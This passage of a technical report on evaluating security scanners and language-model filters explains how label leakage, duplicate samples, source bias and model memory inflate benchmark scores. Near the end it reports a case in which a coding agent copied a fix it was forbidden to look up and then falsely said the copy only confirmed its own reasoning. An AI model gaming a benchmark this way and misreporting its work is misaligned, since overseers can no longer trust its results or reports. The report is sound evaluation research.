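Teams normally test all their versions on the same findings, so the scores rise and fall together and chance raises the top score less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best of 20 would score about 66% instead of 69%. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best one is still worthwhile, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose it as an estimate of future precision.

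### Less visible routes

Information from the labels can reach a scanner through many ordinary decisions:

- **Thresholds.** Developers try several confidence cut-offs and keep the one that gives the best score. Agent Audit, for example, has empirically set thresholds and more than 20 false-positive reductions, so it matters which data its developers used to choose them.
- **Path exclusions.** A filter ignores `examples/` or `tests/` because the findings there were false in the labelled repositories.
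- **Dropped rules.** Developers switch off a rule because all its findings in the sample were false. If there were only five, the rule's true precision could still be as high as 45% (own calculation).
- **Prompt examples.** Developers paste findings that a language model misjudged into its instructions, together with the right answers, and then test the model on the same findings.
- **Choice of release.** A company tests every release on one benchmark and advertises the release with the highest score.
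- **Revised labels.** Reviewers look again only at findings that counted against the scanner. They correct labels that made its score too low, but never discover the ones that made it too high.
- **Rules for known misses.** These inflate recall, as with the four missed skills in the first section.

*How a public AI-app SAST benchmark made our detector 15% better* (Agbetsise, 2026) is an unusually open account of writing rules for known misses. The vendor of the getdebug scanner built a benchmark of deliberately vulnerable AI applications and ran the scanner on the first two, where it found 3 of 13 and 4 of 15 labelled vulnerabilities. The developers read the misses and added two patterns the same day. One detects commands and database queries built from a tool's arguments, and the other detects API keys that a server sends back to the user. Recall rose from 23% to 38% in the first application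 and from 27% to 40% in the second.

The percentages correspond to two more vulnerabilities found in each application (own arithmetic). Both patterns describe real mistakes, and the developers wrote tests to check that the patterns don't match some similar-looking safe code. But the patterns came from these misses, so only a run on somebody else's applications would show how much of the gain carries over.

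The benchmark's labels are in a separate repository so that scanners can't read them during a scan, but the developers who write the scanners' rules can still read them.

Agbetsise also plans to widen a label. The scanner reported an unlimited data stream at line 42, where the code requests the stream, but the label was at line 48, where a loop reads from it. The benchmark allows a difference of up to five lines, so it counted this as a miss. Widening the label is reasonable and would raise recall on the first application to 6 out of 13, or 46% (own arithmetic). For the correction to be fair, the developers would also have to look for hits that counted only because the five-line margin was too generous.

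### The Golden Features

Long-running research on false alarms from FindBugs, a tool that looks for mistakes in Java programs, shows how hard these leaks can be to notice. Researchers collected 116 measurements that might predict whether developers would act on a warning, such as the age of the file and the warning's priority. They selected 23 of these and called them the "Golden Features". Later studies trained models on them and reported up to 98% precision and 96% recall.

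Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, reproduced these results on nine projects, with an average F1 of 0.88. They then investigated why the models did so well.

The labels came from the projects' history. Researchers took each warning in an old version of a project and checked whether FindBugs still reported it two years later. If it had disappeared but the file still existed, they assumed somebody had fixed the problem and labelled the warning actionable. If it was still there, they labelled it a false alarm.

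Five of the Golden Features used these same labels. One was calculated for each file as

(actionable warnings − false alarms) / all warnings in the file

The calculation included the warning that the model was supposed to classify. If a file had only one warning, the feature was 1 when the warning was actionable and −1 when it was a false alarm, so it revealed the correct label. In files with more warnings, it still strongly indicated the label. Nobody using the filter at the time could have calculated the feature, because it depended on what developers would do over the next two years.

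The second problem was duplication. The models trained on warnings from a version up to six months older than the test version, and most of those warnings were still in the test version with the same labels. Removing these repeats cut the number of test warnings from 15,695 to 2,615, a drop of 83% (own arithmetic). Kang and colleagues also got an F1 of 0.75 from a deliberately crude classifier, which looked for a training warning of the same kind in a Java class of the same name and copied its label.

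| What the model could use | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 features, with repeated warnings | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Only the five leaked features | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| No leaked features | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| No repeated warnings | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| No leaked features or repeated warnings | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Removing only the repeated warnings didn't lower the score, because the leaked features alone kept it high. A researcher who had fixed only the duplication might have concluded that the original results were sound.

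Without either leak, the model's F1 was 0.31, lower than that of a program that called every warning actionable. Kang and colleagues give that program's F1 as 0.37 in one place and 0.52 in another. When they recalculated the five leaked features using only information available at the time, the model's F1 rose to 0.38, still below the program's 0.43 on the same data.

Once the leakage was removed, the Golden Features looked worse than they were because many of the labels were wrong. Two of the researchers examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared and could confirm only 49% as actionable. Another 13% were false alarms, and they couldn't classify the other 38%, often because developers had rewritten the code for some other reason. When the test included only confirmed actionable warnings, the model's F1 rose to 0.61, slightly above the simple program's 0.57.

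### Filters based on language models

More recent filters, including the one Firmis used, give a warning and the surrounding code to a general-purpose language model. The model doesn't need training on labelled warnings from the same project, so the features can't leak labels as they did in the FindBugs studies. But developers still choose the model, its instructions and its tools, and they can tune these choices on the test data.

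In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) kept the choice of filter separate from at least part of the testing. They compared 12 combinations of models and agent software on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java test programs. Between them, four ordinary scanners flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best combination, the coding agent SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed these alarms and reduced that share to 6.3%.

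Choosing the best of 12 combinations could hardly have inflated this result, because there were 1,303 false alarms to review and the next-best combination left 11.2% of the safe programs flagged. A bigger question was whether the best combination would do as well on real software. Xiong and Zhang tested it on two samples of 50 CodeQL alerts each, one from Java projects and one from C and C++ projects. Their published percentages give the counts for both samples and imply that the agent reached a verdict on 47 of the 50 Java alerts (own arithmetic).

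| Test | False alarms removed | True findings removed |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark | about 94% | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |
| Real Java projects | 18 of 28 (64%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Real C and C++ projects | 21 of 22 (95%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |

On the Java projects, the winning agent removed far fewer false alarms than on the benchmark, and another agent using the same model did better. On the C and C++ projects, the winning agent did as well as on the benchmark. These projects are the cleaner test because their bugs were fixed at least ten months after the model's training ended.

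It was also a fairly easy one. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms were about unused variables, judging from the cases that a simplified version of the agent got wrong. An agent can often settle such an alarm by searching for another use of the variable, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle alarms about command injection or agent configuration.

In the C and C++ test, Xiong and Zhang could also have made the kind of selection described above. A version of the agent that couldn't read configuration files judged 49 of the 50 alerts correctly, one more than the full version. They kept the full version, which they had chosen beforehand, as their main result. Switching because of one alert would have turned the test into another round of tuning.

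Another way to get independent labels is to use decisions people made in their normal work. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 warnings from private code at the Chinese company Tencent. Developers and then a second group of reviewers had judged the warnings during routine code review, and only 105 were real bugs. The best method, which combines a language model with program analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model. In the best case, where it kept every real bug, precision would have risen from 24% to between 84% and 94% (own arithmetic).

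The filter's developers didn't assign these labels, which is a clear advantage. But the test covered only three types of bug, and Du and colleagues left out warnings that lacked context or came from deprecated code. Some of those warnings would probably have been harder for the filter, and a filter in daily use would have to handle them.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on four datasets that they had labelled by hand and say the models hadn't seen before. The best F1 ranged from 0.52 on one dataset to 0.96 on another. A good score on one dataset is therefore little guarantee of a good score on another, even if no labels leaked.

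They also found weaknesses in earlier tests. In one test, a filter called LLM4FPM dismissed 37 of 43 real-world warnings that experts had confirmed as false. The test included no warnings confirmed as true, so it couldn't show whether the filter would also dismiss real bugs, and a program that dismissed everything would have scored 43 out of 43.

### Two defences of tuned scores

As the first section explained, leakage doesn't require a trained model. In the loop above, the developers look at errors and keep the changes that reduce them, just as a training algorithm does. Hand-written rules can therefore overfit too, so their score on the tuning set isn't a fair measure, although some developers argue that it is because only machine learning can overfit.

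The same issue comes up in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U's *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. They wrote a detector with fixed conditions to find changes that made these rules narrower. They revised the conditions after inspecting the detector's output, and scored the final version on 120 changes that one of them had already labelled. They still emphasize that the detector learned nothing from the data and that no part of their collection is a training set.

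The revisions probably had little effect on the measured precision. The reviewer could judge 58 of the changes that the detector flagged, and 48 of them were correctly flagged, a precision of 83%. The revisions had added six flagged changes. Even if all six were among the 48, precision without them would have been 42 out of 52, or 81% (own arithmetic). The developers' descriptions of the changes, which the reviewer didn't see, provide an independent check. They mentioned false alarms or similar reasons about ten times as often for flagged changes as for unrelated ones. Still, the 83% was measured for a hand-written rule on labels that existed before its final revision, and a new sample would have been better evidence.

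A stronger defence is that some filters rely on facts that hold in any repository. For example, Python's `shlex.quote` makes a string safe to use in a Unix shell command, so a filter that recognizes this function should also work on code the team has never read.

The fact will carry over, but the increase in precision may not, because it depends on how often the situation occurs. Suppose 30 of the 140 false findings in the worked example involve properly quoted strings, mostly because one large repository uses them everywhere. A filter that removes these raises precision from 30% to 35%. If only 8 of the fresh false findings involve quoted strings, the same filter raises precision to just 31%. The team wrote this filter because quoted strings were common in the findings it had read, so they will probably be less common elsewhere.

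A filter can also be wrong when the fact behind it is right. For example, it might dismiss a finding because the function calls `shlex.quote`, without checking that the call protects the dangerous string. The labelled findings may include no case where the call protects some other string, so the error would show up only on new code. Facts about people's habits are even less reliable. Code in a `tests` folder usually doesn't run in a finished product, but the author of a malicious agent skill can put a script there and tell the agent to run it.

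Filters based on general facts are still the best kind to write, and they usually lose less of their benefit on new code than filters written for one particular file. The tuning set can't show how much they lose.

### What tuned scores are still good for

A labelled set remains useful after tuning. Developers can run the scanner on it after every change to check that old false alarms haven't returned and known vulnerabilities are still reported. They can also use it to rule out bad filters early, since a filter that performs poorly on the findings its author studied is unlikely to do better on others. If a filter removes a true finding from the set, they can examine why.

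The precision from step 2, before any tuning, is also still a fair estimate for the original scanner. In the worked example, the team could honestly publish that 30% and add that it has since written filters whose effect on new code it hasn't measured. The 65% is probably too high for new findings, unless they come from easier code.

Cross-validation divides the labelled findings into, say, five parts. A program builds a filter using four parts and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test once. This can give a fair estimate from the same labels if the program builds each filter from scratch, without any information from the part it will be tested on.

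A person who has read all 200 findings can't do that. Testing the finished filters on each part gives five results that add up to the same 56 true findings out of 86, because the filters already reflect all five parts. Asking the author to write new filters from only four parts doesn't help much, since the author still remembers the fifth. Five developers could each read a different four fifths and write their own filters, but that would measure how well such developers write filters on average, not how good the existing filters are.

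Cross-validation still works for steps that a computer can repeat in full, such as choosing a threshold. But if the threshold applies to scores from rules that somebody wrote after reading all the findings, the cross-validated precision will still be too high. Correcting it requires findings that the rules' author hasn't seen, and a later section covers how to set some aside before tuning starts.

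### Checking what the filters remove

Precision does not measure how many true findings a filter suppresses. On the OWASP Benchmark, about 93% of the findings left by the filter that Xiong and Zhang selected would be true, even though the filter dismisses 22% of the real vulnerabilities (own arithmetic). This loss also tends to look smaller on a tuning set than it is, because developers adjust any filter that removes a finding they know to be true. In the worked example, the filters removed 4 of the 60 true findings in the tuning set but 6 of the 60 fresh ones.

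The team therefore needs to save the suppressed findings and review a random sample of them, because reviewing only the displayed findings would reveal none of the true ones the filters hid. Suppose the scanner produces 10,000 findings in normal use and the filters suppress 3,450, the same share as on the fresh set. Reviewers examine a random 200 of the suppressed findings and find that 17 are true. That suggests the filters hid about 290 true findings, with a plausible range of roughly 185 to 455 (own calculation).

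Sampling from each filter and each type of vulnerability separately also helps, because a single sample of all suppressed findings could miss a problem that affects only a rare type. The filter in Xiong and Zhang's study wrongly dismissed only 2% of the command injection vulnerabilities on the OWASP Benchmark, but 77% of those involving weak cryptography. A team that found this could keep the filter for command injection and switch it off for cryptography.

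The reviews need to continue because filters tend to accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U measured this across nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of rules for monitoring logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, such as the name of a backup program whose legitimate activity looks suspicious. They detected 1,642 changes that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they started and 37 wider. About 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

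Many exclusions are also easy for an attacker to exploit. Of those based on a file path, 64% would apply to any program with the right file name or location, even one without special permissions. These exclusions are public, so an attacker could look them up and avoid the alarm by giving a malicious program a matching name.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest that exclusions last because they remove the alarms that would otherwise make somebody reconsider them. Their data can't prove this, but about three quarters of the exclusions that maintainers removed were removed within a year, which fits the explanation. Maintainers didn't seem to reconsider exclusions sooner when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique, but with only 71 such exclusions, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

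One rule flags programs that load a Windows component used to make backup copies of files, because ransomware often does this before encrypting a disk. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded everything in the two standard folders for installed programs, and that exclusion was still there three and a half years later. They also added a comment asking users to replace the folder names with the exact applications they use.

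Nobody appears to have measured how long filters last in agent code scanners, which differ from security-monitoring rules. But in both, the people who could correct a filter can't see the findings it suppresses. If each new round of labelling uses only the findings the scanner displays, the team will keep finding false alarms to remove but will never find a vulnerability that an earlier filter has hidden.

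## Leakage through copied code, shared sources and model memory

A team can keep its test labels secret and still publish an inflated score. If the development set contains a copy of a test skill, even under another file name, the developers have already seen the answer. Less obvious similarities, such as a shared template or the same author's writing habits, can also inflate the score.

Suppose a test has 200 malicious skills, and 60 of them have a near copy in the development set. A scanner catches 57 of those 60 and 70 of the other 140. Its measured recall is 127 out of 200, or 64%, but its recall on attacks its developers hadn't seen is only 50%.

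### How test items come to resemble development items

| Route | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Two collections include the same skill | Compare hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) |
| Reformatted copy | Someone changes the line endings | Standardize the formatting, then compare hashes |
| Fork | A developer copies a whole MCP server and renames it | Compare commit histories and code |
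| Shared template | A generator puts 50 attacks into one skill | Mask names and addresses, then measure similarity |
| Payload family | Different skills download the same program | Compare download addresses and the programs themselves |
| One author's conventions | Every skill by one team has the same headings | Record who made each item |
| Later version | Version 1.1 repeats most of version 1.0 | Group by repository |
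| Date | All the malicious skills are from the same month | Compare the dates of malicious and benign items |

If a collection's malicious skills are from 2026 and its benign ones are from 2025, a scanner can tell them apart by the product names and software versions they mention.

Published collections often contain copies of the same texts. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang and colleagues found 90 malicious texts that occur in both MalSkillBench and a smaller collection, Agent Skill Malware. They make up 73% of the malicious records in the smaller collection. A team that tuned its scanner on MalSkillBench and then used Agent Skill Malware as an independent test would already have seen most of the malicious skills in that test.

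### From 8,414 records to 4,588 families

Wang and colleagues started with 8,414 malicious records from 11 sources. Removing exact copies left 7,562. They then removed differences such as line endings, trailing spaces and surplus blank lines, which merged 23 more and left 7,539 distinct texts. They also excluded the 34 texts with conflicting labels, which appeared in 162 malicious and 43 benign records (own arithmetic). If such a text had been labelled malicious in the development data and benign in the test data, a scanner that had correctly learned the development label would have been marked wrong in the test.

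Many of the distinct texts were still variations on one another. To find these, Wang and colleagues replaced skill names, web addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders, then calculated a similarity score for pairs of texts:

similarity = 0.36W + 0.28T + 0.14L + 0.12B + 0.10C

Each letter is a number from 0 to 1. W is the overlap in three-word sequences, T compares the texts' weighted word counts, L is the overlap in structural lines, and B is the overlap in terms for behavior such as reading credentials or running commands. C is the share of one text's words that also appear in the other. Two texts were linked if their score was 0.68 or more, and texts connected by a chain of links formed a family.

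The result was 4,588 families, of which 3,219 had only one member. The other 1,369 contained 4,320 texts, so 57% of the distinct texts had at least one close relative (own arithmetic). One family had 146 members from three sources.

The formula gives little weight to behavior, so two skills built on the same document can belong to one family even if their attacks have nothing in common. Being in the same family is therefore evidence of similar documents, but not of related attacks or attackers.

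Two collections can contain related texts even if they share no identical ones. This is true of SkillHarm and SkillSafetyBench, where 26 families include skills from both. Those families cover 42% of SkillHarm's texts and 63% of SkillSafetyBench's.

### Grouping before splitting

The safest way to handle related items is to group them before deciding what goes into the test:

1. Record each item's source, author, repository, parent repository if it is a fork, and date of first publication.
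2. Remove exact and reformatted copies, but keep a list of every place where each text occurred. Set aside any text with conflicting labels.
3. Mask names and addresses, measure the similarity of the remaining items, and link those above a threshold.
4. Also link items that share a repository, generator template or payload. Keep a vulnerable program with its repaired version, and keep together all functions that one commit repaired.
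5. Treat everything connected by these links as one group.
6. Assign whole groups to development or test.
7. For each test item, find the most similar development item, and read the closest pairs to see what the grouping missed.

Benign items need the same treatment as malicious ones. Any step that learns from the data, such as weighting words by rarity, should use only the development set.

The rule for deleting copies should be stricter than the rule for grouping them, because deleting a program by mistake may remove a real test case, while grouping it by mistake does little harm. For example, stripping all spaces and line breaks finds more reformatted copies, but indentation affects what Python code does, so two different programs could look identical once stripped.

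The choice of similarity threshold also affects the grouping. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.75, B and C have 0.72, and A and C have only 0.40. A threshold of 0.68 puts all three in one group, because B connects A to C. A threshold of 0.73 separates C from the others, and 0.80 separates all three.

A low similarity threshold can chain many unrelated items into one family, especially if they share standard text such as installation instructions. Wang and colleagues marked 15 families as possible cases of chaining, including the one with 146 members. Large families are hard to divide fairly, and putting one into the test may remove a whole type of attack from development, which makes the test harder than normal use. A high threshold leaves near copies on both sides of the split, which makes the test too easy.

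To avoid an inflated score, grouping too much is better than grouping too little. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing any scanner's results, then report how the score changes at a lower and a higher one. Having people check pairs just above and just below the threshold also helps. Wang and colleagues used a language model to check 72 pairs from within families, and it classified every pair as sharing a template. They didn't run the same check on pairs from different families, so the number of relatives the method missed is unknown.

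### Three splits of the same skills

Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on MaliciousSkillBench and tested them under three kinds of split. A random split puts 70% of the skills in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test. A family-disjoint split uses the same proportions but keeps each malicious family within one of the three sets. A source-disjoint split reserves whole collections (SkillHarm, the ATR collection and SkillFortify's benchmark) for the test.

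The best classifier used the words and two-word phrases in each skill's main instruction file and gave rarer ones more weight. It learned how strongly each word or phrase suggested a malicious or a benign skill.

| Split | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53 of 1,501 (3.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) | 0.932 |
| Family-disjoint | 81 of 1,501 (5.4%) | 39 of 447 (8.7%) | 0.916 |
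| Source-disjoint | 37 of 839 (4.4%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) | 0.665 |

Keeping each malicious family on one side of the split hardly changed the score, but holding out whole sources lowered it sharply. Almost all of the decline came from false alarms, so a team that reported only recall would have missed it. If 1% of skills were malicious, precision would be 9.4% at the random split's error rates and 1.5% at the source-disjoint split's (own arithmetic).

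The small drop on the family-disjoint split shows that the classifier didn't depend much on having seen other members of a malicious family. It is weaker evidence about benign skills, because Wang and colleagues didn't group those. Near copies of a benign test skill could still have been in training, so the 8.7% may be too low.

### Learning the source instead of the threat

The mix of skills left for development probably explains much of what went wrong. Of the 1,690 benign skills, 1,643 came from SkillTrustBench. Among the skills from all other collections, about 99% were malicious (own arithmetic). A classifier could therefore do well on the development data by treating any skill that didn't resemble those in SkillTrustBench as malicious. On new sources, this shortcut would flag nearly all the malicious skills and most of the benign ones, which matches the results.

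One of the benign skills, which handles events for the website builder Wix, was in the test set under both the random and the source-disjoint split. Scores below zero count as benign. After training on the random split, which included many other skills from the same collection, the classifier scored the Wix skill at −0.36. After training without the three held-out sources, it scored the same text at +0.51 and so flagged it.

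The classifier didn't receive the name of each skill's source, and a search of its most influential words found no dataset names. It could still have recognized sources from ordinary vocabulary and the style of their instructions. Document layout seems to matter less, since a classifier that used only length, line count and the numbers of headings, code blocks and links had a macro-F1 of just 0.486 on the random split.

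Wang and colleagues also held out one collection at a time. The last column, calculated for this report, is recall divided by the false positive rate. Random flagging would give a ratio of 1.

| Collection held out | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | 67% | 93% | 0.7 |
| SkillTrustBench | 85% | 76% | 1.1 |
| ATR Skill Security Benchmark | 95% | 63% | 1.5 |
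| SkillFortify's benchmark | 100% | 50% | 2.0 |

The ratio was about 10 on the random split but far lower on every held-out collection. In AgentTrap, the classifier flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones. AgentTrap is unusual because some of its labels may depend on files outside the skill's text, as with the spreadsheet skill that had both labels. But the classifier did little better than chance on SkillTrustBench, which has 4,426 test skills.

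### Why the source split can't isolate one cause

Holding out a source changes many things at once, including the authors, the kinds of attack, the benign skills and the labelling rules. In the source-disjoint test, 87% of the malicious skills came from SkillHarm and 83% of the benign ones from the ATR collection (own arithmetic). Recall therefore mostly measures how the classifier handles one team's attacks, and the false positive rate mostly how it handles another team's benign skills.

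Some simple explanations can be ruled out, at least as the whole cause:

- **Share of malicious skills in the test.** It was 77% in the random test and 61% in the source-disjoint one. With the random split's error rates, the source-disjoint mix would give a macro-F1 of 0.938 (own calculation), so the mix didn't cause the drop.
- **Too many malicious skills in training.** Wang and colleagues removed malicious skills until both classes were the same size. The false positive rate on the new sources fell from 62% to 43%, but it was still far above the 6% on the equally balanced random split.
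- **Traces of the generators.** They also removed seven kinds of text that generators had left behind, such as markers around the original skill. The false positive rate stayed at 62%.

The new sources could also be harder to classify. As a rough check, SkillFortify, a scanner that was never trained on any of these splits, flagged 42% of the benign skills in the random test and 50% in the source-disjoint one. That suggests the new benign skills are somewhat harder for a pattern-based scanner, but the increase is small compared with the classifier's jump from 9% to 62%.

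The source-disjoint test may have been too easy on the malicious side, because it didn't keep families apart. About 42% of SkillHarm's texts share a family with SkillSafetyBench, so they had relatives among the skills available for development. The classifier caught 693 of SkillHarm's 728 skills. Even if all 35 misses were among the skills without such relatives, recall on those would still be about 92% (own arithmetic), so template sharing with SkillSafetyBench can't account for most of the high recall.

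To separate the remaining causes, an evaluator would have to change one at a time. For example, they could take benign skills from a single marketplace, label them all by the same rules, and hold out the skills of some authors. If false alarms then rose on the held-out skills, differences in labelling or marketplace would be less likely to explain the rise.

### Splitting by date

A time-ordered split puts older items in the development set and newer ones in the test set. This resembles normal use, since developers can only learn from attacks that have already happened. It also prevents the repaired version of a program from being in the development set while the older, vulnerable version is in the test set, which can happen with a random split.

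The evaluator should date each item by when it first became public, because the download date can be months later and an attacker can put any date inside a file. The evaluator should also use the version of the scanner that existed at the dividing date. A later version may include rules written for attacks from the test period, as with the antivirus databases in the earlier section on malicious collections.

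Splitting the data by date doesn't remove copies. If an attacker publishes a skill in January and 50 variations of it in March, a February split puts 50 variations of a development item in the test set. Removing them gives a better estimate of recall on new attacks, but keeping them may be more realistic, since catching repeats is part of a scanner's job. Suppose the scanner catches 48 of the 50 repeats and 20 of 50 new attacks. Its overall recall is 68%, but reporting 96% for repeats and 40% for new attacks is more useful because the overall figure depends on how many repeats are in the test set.

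A time-ordered test also covers only a short period, so one campaign could dominate it. Repeating the split at several dates shows how much the result depends on the date chosen.

### The record in ordinary vulnerability data

Research on vulnerabilities in ordinary software had the same problems before agent skills existed. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the vulnerable functions in the test sets of four popular datasets also appeared in the training sets. The share was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul and 3.3% in DiverseVul. DiverseVul's makers had already used hashes to remove duplicates, but copies that differed only in spacing had different hashes and were kept.

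Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset to avoid this leakage. They removed all spaces and line breaks before comparing functions, then put the oldest 80% in training, the next 10% in validation and the newest 10% in the test. They kept functions changed by the same commit together because developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split could put one in training and another in the test.

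StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model had an F1 of 3% on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul instead raised this to 18%. The models in these tests are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison is still a useful example of how much a benchmark can inflate a model's score.

Exact copies explain only a small part of the drop. An F1 of 68% requires a recall of at least 52%, so even if the model caught every copied function, its recall on the rest of BigVul's vulnerable functions would have been at least 45% (own calculation). The datasets also differed in other ways. An earlier manual check found that only a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct. In PrimeVul's test, 2.7% of the functions were vulnerable (own arithmetic), which makes a high F1 much harder to reach.

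*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) examined seven datasets, including PrimeVul. Cleaning reduced their 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions to 100,745. In 88% of the removed pairs (own arithmetic), the "fixed" function was the same as the vulnerable one apart from spacing, and nearly all of these pairs were in BigVul. Most of the removed pairs were therefore not duplicates of other pairs.

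They also found that 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities were in DiverseVul, which Ding and colleagues drew on to build PrimeVul. A model trained on one and tested on the other has therefore not been tested on independent data.

To get a better one, Li and colleagues made a separate benchmark, BenchVul, and removed its functions from all the training data.

| Training data | Score on the same dataset | Score on BenchVul |
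|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 |

The dataset with the highest score on its own test had the lowest score on BenchVul. But Li and colleagues built both TitanVul and BenchVul from the same seven datasets and used language models to help filter both. They removed shared functions, but the two could still contain similar projects and reflect similar criteria for a clear vulnerability, which may explain part of TitanVul's advantage.

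The same applies even more to the last experiment, in which a system of language-model agents wrote extra training examples that raised the score on BenchVul from 0.767 to 0.874. That system had also written some of BenchVul's functions. None of the examples were duplicates, but code from one generator can share a style, so the gain on functions from real projects is better evidence than the gain on the whole benchmark.

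### What a language model may remember

A scanner may have been exposed to the test code even if an evaluator removes every copy from the development set. Many scanners use a language model as the judge, and the test code may be in that model's pretraining data, the large body of text used for its initial training. A public vulnerability has an advisory, a fix and often several blog posts. A model that has memorized them can name the vulnerable function without analyzing it.

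In 2025, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tried to measure this in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* They gave five language models the source files that developers had changed to fix a vulnerability, and asked which methods were vulnerable. One hundred cases were public vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. The other 35 came from Teamscale, a commercial product whose code and security reports aren't public.

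Average precision was 56% on the public code and 34% on the private code, where F1 was also about 20 percentage points lower. All five models did worse on the private code, although the differences for Gemini 1.5 Pro could have been due to chance.

Model memory is a plausible explanation for the gap, but all the private cases came from one company's code, which might also be harder to analyze. The private set also had more access-control problems and fewer injections. This difference in mix doesn't explain the gap, because reweighting the public cases to match the private set would raise their average recall from 67% to 70%, compared with 45% on the private code (own arithmetic). However, vulnerabilities of the same broad type can still differ greatly in difficulty.

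Dozono and colleagues also split the public cases by date. All five models had a lower F1 on the 19 vulnerabilities with CVE records from 2023 or later than on the 81 older ones, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini had any statistically significant decline. This was a weak test of whether the models remembered the cases, because 18 of the 19 records were from 2023. The two Claude models had training cutoffs in 2024, so they could have seen all 18. GPT-4o and o3-mini had a cutoff of October 2023 and could have seen many of them.

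Including test code in training data doesn't always raise a score. McCully, Hastings and Xu (2024), in *Impact of Data Snooping on Deep Learning Models for Locating Vulnerabilities*, deliberately included test samples when training the models that turn code into numbers for a vulnerability detector. The best F1 fell from 89.7% to 88.6% with one type of model and rose from 84.2% to 85.4% with another. The training data for these models included the test code but not its labels, which may explain the small effect. Advisories and fixes reveal the labels, so this experiment offers little reassurance about models trained on them.

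Publishing a benchmark can contribute to leakage. Wang and colleagues have published a readable version of all 9,740 skills in MaliciousSkillBench. This lets others check their results, but language models trained after August 2026 may have been trained on the skills and their labels.

### Answers left in the workspace

A scanner that can open files and run commands may find the answer during the test. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes this happening in a benchmark by the security company Endor Labs, in which AI coding agents write fixes for known vulnerabilities. The instructions prohibited looking at the project's history or searching the web. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix a vulnerability in Mako, a Python library for web templates. It found an installed copy of Mako with the fix already applied in a folder called `.tox`, and copied the fix character for character.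 It then wrote that the copy had only confirmed its own reasoning, although its earlier work contained no such reasoning.

A review of the benchmark confirmed 182 cases in which agents recovered an existing fix. Only six involved copies in the workspace. In 137, the agents recalled the fix from memory, reproducing long comments, typing errors or CVE numbers that were in the original fix but not in the task. At least 35 of the other 39 involved project history or the web (own arithmetic). After Endor Labs adjusted for these cases and corrected some scoring errors, Claude Opus 4.8's share of secure solutions fell from 23.5% to 14.5% in one setup and from 24.7% to 20.7% in another.

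The count of 137 is probably too low, because a model can remember a fix and write it in different words. Memory is even harder to detect in a scanner than in a coding agent, whose fix may contain a telltale comment. A scanner only has to report a file, a line and a type of vulnerability, so a remembered answer looks the same as one based on analysis.

The workspace is easier to check. Before the test, the evaluator can search it for the text of the official fix, then remove the commit history, other installed versions of the project, and release notes that mention the vulnerability. The names of security tests can also reveal the answer, as a file called `test_path_traversal.py` does by naming the type of vulnerability.

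### Comparing the checks

| Check | What it prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Use vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training cutoff | Memory of the advisory and the fix | Vulnerable code that was public before the cutoff |
| Use private code | Memory of the code and its security reports | Open-source code copied into the private project |
| Rename or rewrite the samples | Recognition from names, comments and exact wording | Recognition from the program's structure |
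| Block network access | Looking up the answer during the test | Memory and files already in the workspace |

The easiest check for leakage is to compare the test code's date with the training cutoff of every model in the scanner, including any that filter its findings. The evaluator should also look for the oldest public copy of the vulnerable code, which may be much older than the CVE. Code written after all the cutoffs is safer than old code with a new CVE, although developers may have written some of it with a language model, which would make it easier for similar models to predict.

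Private code protects better against model memory, but it is hard to obtain, and other researchers usually can't check the results. One company's code also has its own conventions, so a test on it has the same weakness as a test on a single held-out source. If the scanner sends code to an outside model, the evaluator needs an agreement that the provider won't train on that code. Without one, the code can serve as a clean test only once.

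Blocking network access is essential when testing a scanner that uses tools, but some scanners have legitimate reasons to download package information. Giving them a local copy from before the vulnerability became public lets them work without revealing the answer.

Compagna proposes renaming identifiers, reorganizing modules and changing comments so that models no longer recognize a project. The evaluator must then confirm that the original exploit still works. Rewriting is riskier for skills whose attack consists of instructions, because changing the wording can make the attack weaker or more obvious.

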